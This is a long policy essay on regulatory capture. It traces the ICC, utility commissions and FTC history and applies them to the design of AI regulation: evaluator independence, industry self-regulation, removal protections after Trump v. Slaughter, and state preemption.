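Thomas Cooley, the ICC's first chairman, was running part of the bankrupt Wabash railroad for a federal court when President Cleveland picked him. Despite this tie to the industry, the ICC under Cooley started ordering railroads to charge specific maximum rates, which they were unlikely to have wanted. Aldace Walker, another of the first five commissioners, resigned in 1889 to run an association that western railroads had formed to stop rate cutting. Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* describes a similar move by Charles Francis Adams, who went from the Massachusetts board to a post with the eastern railroads'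 pool and then became president of the Union Pacific.

None of these men broke the law by changing jobs, and there's no good evidence that Adams went easy on railroads to get a job. But when a colleague leaves for a much better-paid job in the industry, the commissioners who stay have a reason to be agreeable to the industry long before anyone makes them an offer.

A regulator that depends on companies for its facts can end up favoring them without any bribe or job offer. In their early years, the Massachusetts board and the ICC could both ask companies hard questions but relied on them for the answers.

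An AI company's leaders can similarly control the staff who are meant to check them. According to Caputo (2024), *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, OpenAI's chief executive chose the members of the safety advisory group, which decided which warnings about a model reached the board. Caputo suggested that the board should have to approve those appointments, and that the company should protect safety staff from dismissal and set aside a fund for their work that didn't depend on the company's growth. These protections would also help a regulator, which has to rely partly on what safety staff tell it. Caputo admits that they would slow the company down and might still fail, since OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in November 2023 and he was reinstated within days.

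### Samuel Insull asks for regulation

An industry can also shape a commission before it is created. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, called for public control of electricity prices in a speech on June 7, 1898. He argued that competition frightened investors and so made electric companies pay too much for capital. He proposed giving each company the exclusive right to serve an area in return for letting a public body set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit (*1898's Historic Speech*, Public Utilities Fortnightly).

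Suppose an electric company needs $10 million for its plant. If investors fear that a rival will string wires down the same streets, they might demand 8 percent. If the company has the area to itself, they might accept 5 percent, which saves $300,000 a year. A commission could make the company pass this saving on to customers, who would also not have to pay for two sets of wires. But if the commission were weak, the company could keep the savings and charge a monopoly price as well.

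McDonald (1958), in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*, admires Insull as a realist who shocked his contemporaries by insisting that monopoly required public control. McDonald also traces part of the movement to the National Civic Federation, where business leaders worked with union officials and academics. John R. Commons studied city utilities for the Federation before he drafted Wisconsin's 1907 law, so utility executives had a part in the research behind a model statute. Their involvement doesn't make it a bad statute, since it let the commission value the companies' property and prescribe their accounts, which no company would have asked for if it only wanted protection.

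Utility executives also had reason to fear the alternatives to state commissions, which were city councils that sold franchises for bribes and cities that took over the plants. The economic historian Werner Troesken, in a passage that Econlib (2007) reproduces, argued that every arrangement had its own form of corruption. State commissions tended to fall under the industry's control, while city-owned utilities handed out jobs to political supporters. He thought corruption got worse under each system until politicians had to replace that system with another.

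In 1926 Insull gave $125,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, the chairman of the Illinois commission that regulated Insull's companies. Smith won the election, but the Senate refused to seat him.

### The Federal Trade Commission's utility inquiry

In 1928 the Senate ordered an investigation of the electric and gas industry. The companies could not stop it, but they helped persuade senators to assign it to the Federal Trade Commission, which they expected to be gentler than a Senate committee. But the commission's lawyers spent seven years taking testimony and going through company files, and published the results in dozens of volumes.

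The inquiry exposed a large publicity campaign by the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, and its state committees. They had paid professors, sent newspapers ready-made editorials and pressed publishers to change schoolbooks that favored public ownership. The association's director, Merlin Aylesworth, had chaired Colorado's utility commission before he went to work for the industry. He advised managers to put local economics professors on a small retainer and not to worry about the cost, because "the public pays the expense". Companies could indeed count publicity as an operating cost and recover it in their rates.

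An industry can also influence its regulator indirectly, by changing what voters, teachers and journalists think is reasonable, which in turn affects what commissioners think. The best remedy for this was disclosure. Exposure of the National Electric Light Association's publicity campaign discredited it so badly that it dissolved in 1933, and in 1935 Congress passed a strict law on utility holding companies. An AI regulator could require developers to report what they spend on think tanks, university research and advertising about AI policy. Much of the work they fund is honest, but disclosure would let readers know who paid for it.

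### Did the railroads want a commission?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads were the main supporters of federal regulation. They wanted to stop rate wars, but their pools kept breaking down because each member could gain by secretly cutting its price. A government could punish members that did this. Albert Fink, who organized some of the largest pools, wrote as early as 1876 that voluntary cooperation might fail and that government authority might be needed.

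In 1884 Adams, by then a director of the Union Pacific, told a congressman that everything depended on the commissioners, and that "in the hands of the right men, any bill would produce the desired results" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2008). This seems to support Kolko, since it may mean that railroads could accept any law if they liked the people who ran it. But Adams had believed since his years in Massachusetts that good commissioners mattered more than strong powers, and he may have meant only that.

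Kolko's argument fits the Elkins Act of 1903, which many railroads welcomed because it stopped rebates, much better than it fits the Act of 1887. The 1887 Act banned pooling, which railroads most wanted the government to allow and enforce. Robert Bradley and Roger Donway also found misquotations and weak citations in Kolko's work, according to a summary of their critique on MasterResource, a free-market energy blog. They add that he took railroad officials' statements at face value even when the officials had made them under threat of legislation. Executives who expect a law to pass often say they support regulation so that they can help write it.

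Richard Olney's letter of December 28, 1892, is probably the most quoted document in this debate. Olney was a Boston railroad lawyer, and Charles Perkins, the president of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy, had asked him about getting rid of the ICC. Olney advised against it. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the older the commission got, the more it would lean towards "the business and railroad view of things". In March 1893 Olney became attorney general, which put him in charge of the government lawyers the ICC relied on to enforce its orders.

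Olney's letter to Perkins is good evidence of how a clever railroad lawyer thought, but people often use it to support more than it can. Perkins wanted to abolish the commission, which doesn't fit well with the idea that railroads had arranged to create it. Olney was also describing a very weak ICC. After Congress gave it real power over rates, the ICC used that power in 1911 to refuse increases the railroads badly wanted, which suggests it wasn't taking the railroad view by then.

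### Theories of capture and decline

In the 1950s, political scientists developed Olney's prediction about age into a theory. Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the ICC was wasting away. The farmers and shippers who had fought for it had lost interest, so it depended on the railroads for political support and helped them in return. Marver Bernstein, who quoted Olney's letter in his 1955 book on independent commissions, thought most commissions went through a life cycle. A scandal or crisis produces a new agency, which starts out energetic. The public then stops paying attention, the agency settles into routine, and it ends up mainly protecting the industry it regulates.

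In a 1971 article, the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He didn't think a regulator had to decline before it served the industry. Stigler treated regulation like a product. In his account, the government can offer an industry subsidies, fixed prices, barriers against newcomers and limits on rival products, and the industry provides votes and money in return. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

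His argument depends on how costs and benefits are spread. Suppose a licensing rule costs 50 million customers $4 a year each and brings five companies an extra $40 million each. The customers lose $200 million in total, the same amount the companies gain. But no customer will spend a day fighting over $4, while each company can hire plenty of lobbyists for a small part of its $40 million.

Other historians see many groups with conflicting interests. Lee Benson gave New York merchants a leading role in the campaign for railroad regulation, and California's shippers disagreed with one another. The legal historian William Novak, in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (2014), rejects the idea that the reformers were naive. According to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, he argues that they worried constantly about corporate influence when they designed commissions, although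 nobody called it capture yet. The bans on railroad stock and free passes support his view. The law professor Richard Epstein makes a similar point in the title of an essay in ProMarket's 2022 collection marking fifty years of Stigler's theory: interest-group politics still thrives, but "industry often comes second".

Moss and Carpenter argue in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture varies in degree and kind, and that the evidence for it has long been weak. This is the most useful position for someone designing a regulator, because safeguards are worth designing only if capture is common enough to matter but not inevitable.

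### Trucking in 1935

Congress put interstate trucking under the ICC in 1935, when the commission was 48 years old, which makes trucking a good test of the theories. Boehm blames railroad lobbying for the new law, which clearly helped the railroads. Truckers needed a certificate to enter the business, had to publish their rates where competitors could read them, and faced limits on how often they could change them. Limiting a rival product is one of the benefits on Stigler's list.

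Others besides the railroads also wanted the law. In 1925 the Supreme Court had ruled that states couldn't keep new interstate truck and bus lines off their roads in order to limit competition. This left a gap in regulation much like the one after the *Wabash* case, and state regulators asked Congress to fill it. Joseph Eastman, a respected ICC commissioner who often criticized the railroads, drafted the bill because he wanted to coordinate all forms of transport. Many politicians in the Depression thought too much competition was ruining the economy. Larger trucking companies also came to support the bill because it would protect them from newcomers charging lower rates. Farmers got an exemption for trucks carrying unprocessed crops and livestock.

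The railroads gained little from their efforts in the end. Their share of intercity freight fell from about three-quarters in 1929 to less than half in 1960. Established trucking companies did better, and when Congress set out to loosen the rules in 1980, their trade association and the truck drivers' union fought to keep the rules in place.

The 1935 law is weak evidence that the ICC had grown worse with age, because Congress made the decision and several groups wanted it. The way the ICC then used its power is stronger evidence. It readily gave certificates to companies that were already operating but made newcomers show that the public needed them, and existing carriers could object at the hearings. Even an honest commission can favor existing companies under a rule like that, because it hears from the companies a newcomer might help replace without customers there to answer them.

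An AI developer's license should not depend on whether the market needs another developer. If it depends only on meeting a safety standard, existing companies have far fewer ways to keep out competitors, although they can still lobby for a standard that is expensive to meet.

### How AI companies try to influence policy

AI companies and their investors have put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes what it considers excessive AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

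The results have been mixed. Caputo notes that companies argued for self-regulation when California considered SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill, and that the governor vetoed it in 2024 partly on such grounds. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after changes that brought it closer to California's weaker law. But Illinois passed its audit requirement almost unanimously. The AI industry is also divided, much as California's shippers were, and this makes it harder for any one company to get its way. The companies could still agree to support some rules, such as one that only large developers can afford to follow.

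Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the risk of capture is a reason not to write special laws for AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules meant for them, and would rather leave most problems to general law, such as negligence law. General law is harder to capture because no single industry cares about all of it. But a company that wants no AI rules can also use its influence to block them, and the public would then have no regulator to blame. A lawsuit after a catastrophe would also come too late to prevent the harm, and the company might not have enough money to pay for it.

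People also move between companies and government in both directions. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the American AI institute in 2024, and Jade Leung left OpenAI for a senior post at the British one. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. In 2025 the White House gave its AI adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, a waiver to work on AI policy while he still held some AI investments, after he had sold others. These cases show that such ties are common, but they don't show that anyone did a company a favor. Governments would have found it very hard to staff the institutes without hiring from the companies. The industry is also taking part in writing the statute, since Anthropic has circulated its own draft of a federal AI bill.

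### Rules about jobs, money and renewal

Conflict-of-interest rules are the easiest remedy to write. An AI regulator's staff should not own shares in AI developers, and should sell any they have before starting work. This is a bigger sacrifice than it was for railroad men, because some AI researchers hold most of their wealth in shares of a private company that may not let them sell. A law could let researchers who cannot sell join the regulator but bar them from decisions about their old company and its closest competitors. However, there are so few frontier developers that this might leave them with little work.

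A cooling-off period stops officials from taking an industry job for some time after they leave. A one-year wait would probably make such a job less attractive as a reward, but an AI tester's skills could go stale in that time, and good people might turn down a job at the regulator as a result. The government could pay them during the ban. If twenty testers who earned £100,000 each left in a year, paying them half their salary for the next year would cost £1 million. A cheaper rule would let them work for a developer but forbid them to deal with their former agency. This rule would be weaker, but it might be the only one that didn't deter recruits.

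A public advocate ensures that the regulator hears from more than the industry. In 1913 the ICC hired Louis Brandeis, who had argued against the railroads two years earlier, to make sure it heard every side of a new request for higher rates. He infuriated the shippers by concluding that the eastern railroads did need more income. That conclusion made him more useful to the commission, because it could believe him when he opposed the railroads. Many states later set up permanent advocates for utility customers. A public advocate in AI regulation would need access to confidential test results. It would also need the right to go to court when the regulator failed to act, because otherwise only developers would appeal.

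Fees from the industry can free a regulator from yearly budget fights. If large AI developers earned $100 billion in total, a fee of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $100 million, about ten times what the American testing center gets now. But the regulator would lose money whenever it blocked a profitable model. Congress could avoid this by fixing the total amount of fees in the statute and dividing it among the companies. Congress renegotiates fees with drug companies every few years, but it should avoid doing so with AI developers because each negotiation gives the industry a chance to ask for something in return.

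Sunset reviews, which make an agency's powers expire unless the legislature renews them, are meant to counter the decline of agencies as they age. Troesken's account gives some support to the idea that a fresh start helps. But an industry can use each renewal to weaken the agency, or block the vote so that the agency's powers expire. A safer version would require a public review every five years but leave the regulator's powers in place until the legislature changed them.

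### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

An evaluator who depends on a developer for work has a reason not to upset it. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Each factory there normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

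The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment method contributed to the improvement. Smoke is also much easier to remeasure than a model's safety. Still, the result is large enough to be a good reason not to let developers choose their own auditors under laws like the one in Illinois. Developers could pay into a fund, and the state could assign an auditor from an approved list and recheck some of the work. The list would be short at first, and some auditors on it would have worked for the developers, so the state would have to check for conflicts of interest case by case.

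Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes counting hours of outside and inside testing in a way that allows for independence:

weighted hours = hours × independence × access

Independence and access each get a score of up to 1. For access, Mehta suggests 1 for testers who can examine a model's internal workings and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. Suppose a company's own team scores 0.3 for independence and has full access, while an outside team scores 1 for independence but can only send questions. If each spends 1,000 hours, multiplying by both scores gives the company's team 300 weighted hours and the outside team 200. Mehta calls the access scores placeholders, and the totals shouldn't be taken too seriously. But the example illustrates why paying evaluators independently does little good if they can't see enough of the model.

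### Licensed private regulators and a supervised industry body

Some proposals would give much of a regulator's work to private organizations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Joining one would be voluntary, and a developer that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing the developer's models. Mehta describes Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's idea of "regulatory markets," in which the government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to compete at achieving them.

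In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) prefers a single industry body that every frontier developer would have to join. He models it on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities firms under the supervision of the SEC. He would build it from the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary group that most of the leading developers already belong to. A new federal agency would approve the body's rules and could overturn its decisions.

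| | Who sets the standards | Does a developer have to take part? | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private bodies | Competing bodies that the government authorizes | No | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| Regulatory markets | Government sets the goals; licensed private regulators work out how to meet them | Yes | Approval to release a model |
| California's SB 813, as Thomas describes it | A state commission, which licenses private verifiers | No | Some protection from liability |
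| Thomas's industry body | The industry, with a federal agency's approval | Yes | The right to operate |

Private bodies could pay market salaries and change their rules quickly. Under FINRA's system, a minor rule change takes effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. Ball adds that nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI, so it makes sense to let several approaches compete.

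The certifying bodies would compete for developers' business, which could reward leniency. Suppose one body would delay a new model, costing its developer $60 million, while another would approve it immediately. If both offer the same protection from lawsuits, the developer will choose the second. The government could withdraw a lax body's authorization, but it would need its own testers to notice the problem. Ball's plan would also affect people who never agreed to it. If a criminal used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could no longer sue the developer, even if a stricter body would have refused to certify the model.

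A single compulsory body avoids this competition, and it would let developers agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law. But that agreement is also its main danger, because the body could use a safety rule to delay a rival or hold back cheaper models, much as Fink's pools let railroads cooperate to keep prices up. Finance had a similar problem in the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, which Thomas mentions. Nasdaq dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar, and researchers found that they hardly ever used odd eighths for many large stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares paid an extra $125 as a result. The industry's own regulator had not stopped the practice, and the SEC later made that regulator put more outsiders on its board.

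Thomas is right that a dozen AI companies would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, but each company would have a seat on the board, and losing one large member's cooperation would matter far more than losing one broker's. He proposes adding independent directors and whistleblower protections, and notes that every kind of regulator faces some risk of capture. He also cites the nuclear industry, which set up its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That body works alongside a public regulator that has its own inspectors, so the example better supports adding an industry body to public regulation than relying on an industry body alone.

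The coupler law of 1893 let the railroads' own trade association set the standard coupler height unless it missed the deadline. All the railroads gained from a common standard. AI developers could draft test methods and reporting forms in the same way. They should not decide whether their own or a competitor's model is safe to release, because they have too much money at stake in those decisions.

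## Dividing control among the president, Congress and the states

Rules about money and jobs can limit a company's influence over a regulator, but they do not determine which politicians control it. In 1887 Congress tried to keep any one president or party from running the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out the most important protection Congress had used. States can still use it, but a new federal AI commission would have to rely on weaker protections.

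### How Congress designed the ICC

The president appointed the ICC's members with the Senate's consent. U.S. Congress then limited what a president could do with them:

| Feature of the 1887 Act | What it guarded against |
|---|---|
| Five members | One official deciding every case alone |
| Six-year terms that ended in different years | A new president replacing the whole commission at once |
| No more than three members from one party | One party holding every seat |
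| Removal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | A president firing a member over an unwelcome decision |
| Full powers for the remaining members when a seat was empty | A vacancy stopping the commission's work |

The first five terms ran for two, three, four, five and six years from January 1, 1887. Benjamin Harrison became president in March 1889. If every commissioner had served a full term, Harrison would have filled one seat at the start of 1890, another a year later, and a third, which made a majority, at the start of 1892, almost three years after taking office. The party limit was easier to get around, since a president could choose a member of the other party who agreed with him.

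The removal clause allowed the president to remove a commissioner for the three listed faults, but it did not state that these were the only grounds. In 1903 the Supreme Court considered the same wording in a law about customs officials and let the president fire one without giving any of those reasons. Those officials had no fixed terms, so limiting removal to the listed faults would have let them stay for life. The ICC's members had fixed terms, which gave them a better argument that they could be removed only for those faults.

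Congress first put the ICC inside the Interior Department, where the secretary had to approve its hiring, salaries and spending. It removed the commission from the department on March 2, 1889, two days before Benjamin Harrison's inauguration. The Congressional Research Service gives two explanations. One scholar credited the secretary of the interior, who had twice asked to be relieved of the job. Louis Brownlow, an expert on public administration, testified in 1951 that John Reagan of Texas, who had led the House's work on the 1887 Act, did not trust a former railroad lawyer like Harrison with the commission. The timing is consistent with Brownlow's account, but he gave it 62 years later, and the legislative record contains no reason for the change.

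### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The main test of for-cause removal, the rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated faults, involved the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. Congress had copied the ICC's removal clause for the FTC in 1914. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. Humphrey died, and his estate sued for his back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the estate. It reasoned that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, so Congress could limit the president's power to remove its members. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on this model.

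President Trump fired two Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of any fault. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her, six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

Chief Justice John Roberts started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to the president. The president can't carry out every law alone, so he needs officers to help. In Roberts's view, those officers use the president's power, and voters can hold the president responsible for them only if he can fire them. Roberts relied heavily on a debate in 1789, when the first Congress set up departments and accepted that the president could remove their heads.

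The FTC writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The Court's majority then counted all three as executive power and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent used the ICC as its main example of a long tradition of limiting the president's power to remove officials. Congress protected the commissioners in 1887, President Cleveland signed the law, and later presidents signed many like it. She argued that 140 years of agreement between Congress and presidents should count for a lot when the Constitution never mentions removal. Roberts answered that repeating a practice does not make it constitutional.

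The ICC is good evidence of what politicians in 1887 thought they could do, but weaker evidence of what the Constitution's framers intended a century earlier. The majority in the new ruling treats the choice to sue as a core executive power, so even the weak ICC of 1887, which had to ask courts to enforce its orders, would probably have lost its protection.

Sotomayor's practical argument is harder to answer. If a president can fire anyone, he can get around a party limit by dismissing the other party's members, and he can end a seven-year term whenever he likes. When the Court ruled, only two of the FTC's five seats were filled.

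One argument for presidential control is that voters can blame a president for a bad regulator, while few could name an FTC commissioner. Another is that for-cause protection shields commissioners captured by industry as well as honest ones. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that Humphrey was a former congressman with close connections to lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

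But Gorsuch also worried that the power had gone to the president. Congress may have given these agencies so much authority because it thought the president would not control them. Taking it back would usually require a two-thirds vote in both houses, since a president would probably veto the bill. He described a company out of favor with the White House facing one agency after another. There are so few frontier AI developers that a president can know all their chief executives personally, and could use an AI regulator to reward or punish particular companies.

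### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court protected one agency, the Federal Reserve, which is the American central bank. President Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denied. In *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continued, because the president had not given her proper notice and a chance to reply. They did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify firing her.

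The majority also held that Congress could protect the Federal Reserve's governors from removal without cause, because it saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States. The early Congresses had created those banks, which influenced the money supply without being under the president's full control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), this is the only exception so far, and judges may look for similar founding-era examples when other officials seek an exception. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw a serious tension between the two decisions.

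An AI commission has no predecessor from the 1790s. Its supporters could argue that a decision about AI made out of panic or revenge would do as much damage as a similar decision about interest rates, but the Court did not base the exception on how much damage political interference could do.

Congress very probably cannot stop the president from firing members of a new federal AI commission without cause if the commission writes binding rules, decides cases against developers or sues them. Congress can still give members fixed terms, but the president could fire them at any time.

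The decision may leave room for a body that only investigates. The majority said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and cited an earlier case that treated gathering information as part of that work. Congress could perhaps create a board whose members are protected from removal to investigate AI accidents and report to Congress, much as the Massachusetts railroad board reported to its legislature, and let a commission under the president issue orders. This is far from certain. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies whose independence is now in danger. An AI board might also have to ask the Justice Department to go to court when a developer refused to hand over its logs.

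### What Congress can still use

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several ways to limit a president's control without restricting removals. Congress can require a quorum (a minimum number of members) for any decision, or require more than a bare majority of votes. It can also keep the Senate's power to reject nominees, make the agency follow set procedures, or give the agency less power.

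Suppose an AI commission has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other. If three votes are enough, the president's party can do whatever it likes. If an order needs four, at least one minority member has to agree, so the two of them together have a veto. The wording of the rule matters a great deal once the president can fire them:

| Votes needed for an order | Can the president's three members act alone? | What happens if the president fires the other two? |
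|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | The remaining three can act |
| Four-fifths of the members in office | No | The remaining three can act, if they all agree |
| Four | No | Nobody can act until a fourth member joins |

Only the last version protects the minority, because a president who fires the minority's members loses the use of the commission. The Senate then has some influence over who replaces them. But a president who wants no AI regulation could fire two members to keep the commission from acting. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, similarly fell below its quorum of three after President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, and it could not decide cases for most of that year. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) warns companies to expect similar delays at other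 agencies.

A four-vote rule also slows decisions when no commissioner has been fired. Suppose testers find that a model can break into hospital computers, and each commissioner has an 80 percent chance of finding the first week's evidence convincing. If they decide independently, the commission has a 94 percent chance of getting three votes that week but only a 74 percent chance of getting four. Party loyalty could widen the gap. One minority-party member might ask for three more weeks of tests, or hold out for an unrelated favor, while the model stayed on sale.

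Congress could reduce this drawback by setting different voting rules for different decisions. Three votes could be enough for a short emergency suspension. The statute could require every large developer to run certain tests, and the commission would need four votes to exempt a developer. If the president fired the minority members, too few members would remain to grant exemptions, and the testing requirement would stay in force.

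Senate confirmation is a weaker check. Senators can refuse a nominee who seems too close to a company or to the president, but they lose most of their influence once they have confirmed someone. The 1887 Act let the ICC work with empty seats, so the Senate could not easily stop it by refusing to fill them. A quorum of four would let senators stop a commission this way, whether they feared an abusive president or wanted to shut the commission down on behalf of a developer.

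Procedural duties are probably the most useful item on the list. Congress could require the commission to publish its staff's test results, as far as security allows, and give written reasons before it cleared or blocked a model. A president could still fire a commissioner over an unwelcome decision, but a replacement who reversed the decision would have to explain to a judge why the evidence now supported the opposite conclusion. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. Following them takes time, though, so the commission should be able to put an emergency order into effect first and explain it fully a few weeks later.

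The law could also require the commission to investigate when somebody else asks. Under the 1887 Act, the ICC had to investigate any complaint that a state railroad commission forwarded. If an AI commission had to do the same for state attorneys general, a president who wanted it to do nothing would have to make it break the law or write an unconvincing report.

None of this protects the staff. The Court did not decide whether a president can dismiss lower officials who have legal protection, but Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger thinks the ruling could give the president direct control over almost all federal employees, according to ABA Journal. For an AI regulator, that control may matter more than who the commissioners are, because a team that knows how to test models for cyberattack skills takes years to build, while a commissioner can be replaced in a day.

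### Elected and appointed state regulators

Article II of the U.S. Constitution sets out the president's powers, so it does not govern state officials. Each state's constitution determines whether its governor can fire a regulator. In California, only the legislature can remove a utility commissioner. It can do so only for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, and it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A state could already give an AI commission the same protection.

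About ten states still elect their utility commissioners, as California did until 1911. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), the best-known case for elections, the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued that a vote for governor covers too many subjects. Because most people care more about schools or taxes, a candidate for governor might gain only 1 percent of the vote by promising cheaper electricity, but 2 percent from advertising that the electric companies paid for. The candidate would then side with the companies and later appoint commissioners who suit them. In a separate election for the commission, electricity prices are the main subject, so a candidate who sides with the companies loses far more votes.

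Besley and Coate compared American states over several decades and found lower residential electricity prices where voters chose the regulators. The finding fits the theory, but few states changed how they chose regulators during those years, so the effect of elections is hard to separate from other lasting differences between the states, such as access to cheap fuel. Some earlier studies had found no clear effect on prices.

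Lower prices can also raise a company's borrowing costs. In a 1995 study, John Formby, Banamber Mishra and Paul Thistle found that electric companies had worse bond ratings in states with elected commissioners, which suggests that lenders expected those commissioners to hold rates down too far. If a company with $2 billion of debt pays half a percentage point more in interest, its costs rise by $10 million a year, which customers may eventually pay.

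Clare Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) suggests that the length of a commissioner's term also matters. She argued that officials who worry about their next job avoid decisions that would make an interest group complain. Utility commissions whose members had longer terms reviewed rates more often, and the households they served had lower bills. Capture theory would predict the opposite if longer terms gave companies more time to win commissioners over.

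Electing commissioners works better for electricity than it would for AI. Households see an electricity bill every month, and in November 2025 Georgia voters angry about theirs voted out two utility commissioners. Voters would have little evidence for judging an AI commissioner, since a careless one might serve for years without a disaster. AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on elections, and their money would have a large influence on a race that few people followed. Appointment for a long term, with removal only for cause, is the better choice for a state AI commission.

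The states already rely on elections, since the attorneys general who enforce the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are all elected. They have many other duties, so a vote for one of them is very weak evidence of the voter's views on AI, which is the problem Besley and Coate described.

### How the ICC displaced Texas freight rates

A state regulator can lose its authority to the federal government even if it is very well designed. Merchants in Shreveport, Louisiana, near the Texas border, competed with those in Dallas and Houston for customers in East Texas. The Texas railroad commission kept rates low on freight that stayed inside the state. Shipping wagons 148 miles from Dallas to Marshall, Texas, cost 36.8 cents per hundred pounds, while shipping them 42 miles from Shreveport to Marshall cost 56 cents, more than five times as much per mile.

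Louisiana's railroad commission complained to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) that railroads charged more to ship goods from Shreveport into Texas than to ship them similar distances within Texas. The ICC set lower maximum rates from Shreveport and ordered the railroads to end the discrimination. The railroads objected that Texas had fixed the rates within the state, and that the 1887 Act did not cover traffic wholly within one state. In the Shreveport case of 1914, the Supreme Court upheld the ICC's order 7–2. It held that Congress could protect interstate trade from harmful local rates, so the railroads could raise their Texas rates to end the discrimination, even above the limits set by the Texas commission.

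The Transportation Act of 1920 expanded federal power further by letting the ICC directly set rates within a state if the state's own rates discriminated against interstate commerce. Wisconsin had capped passenger fares at 2 cents a mile, and the ICC required 3.6 cents so that local passengers would pay their share of the railroads' costs. The Supreme Court upheld that order in 1922.

### The dispute over state AI laws

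Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump sought to limit state AI laws through an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and put conditions on some broadband money for states that had them. It also called for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

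The order also directed the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), both designed as independent commissions, to look for ways to override state laws. After *Slaughter*, a president can fire FTC commissioners who refuse such a request, and very probably FCC commissioners too.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preempting one requires an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by one, and as of December 2026 Congress has not passed a general law preempting state AI rules. The task force can still argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, as the railroad did successfully in *Wabash*, but that argument is harder to win now. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though the law mostly affected farms in other states.

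The Shreveport case gives only limited support for overriding the state AI laws. Texas's railroad rates favored Texas towns over a town in Louisiana, while California's AI law treats a developer the same wherever it is headquartered. Companies can also obey one of the state laws without breaking another. For example, a developer that meets New York's deadline for reporting a serious incident has also met California's longer one.

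The case for a single national law is still serious. Developers sell the same models everywhere, so California can in effect set rules for Texans, who cannot vote in California. The state laws are similar now, but later ones may differ. Railroads had trouble when states approved couplers that did not fit together.

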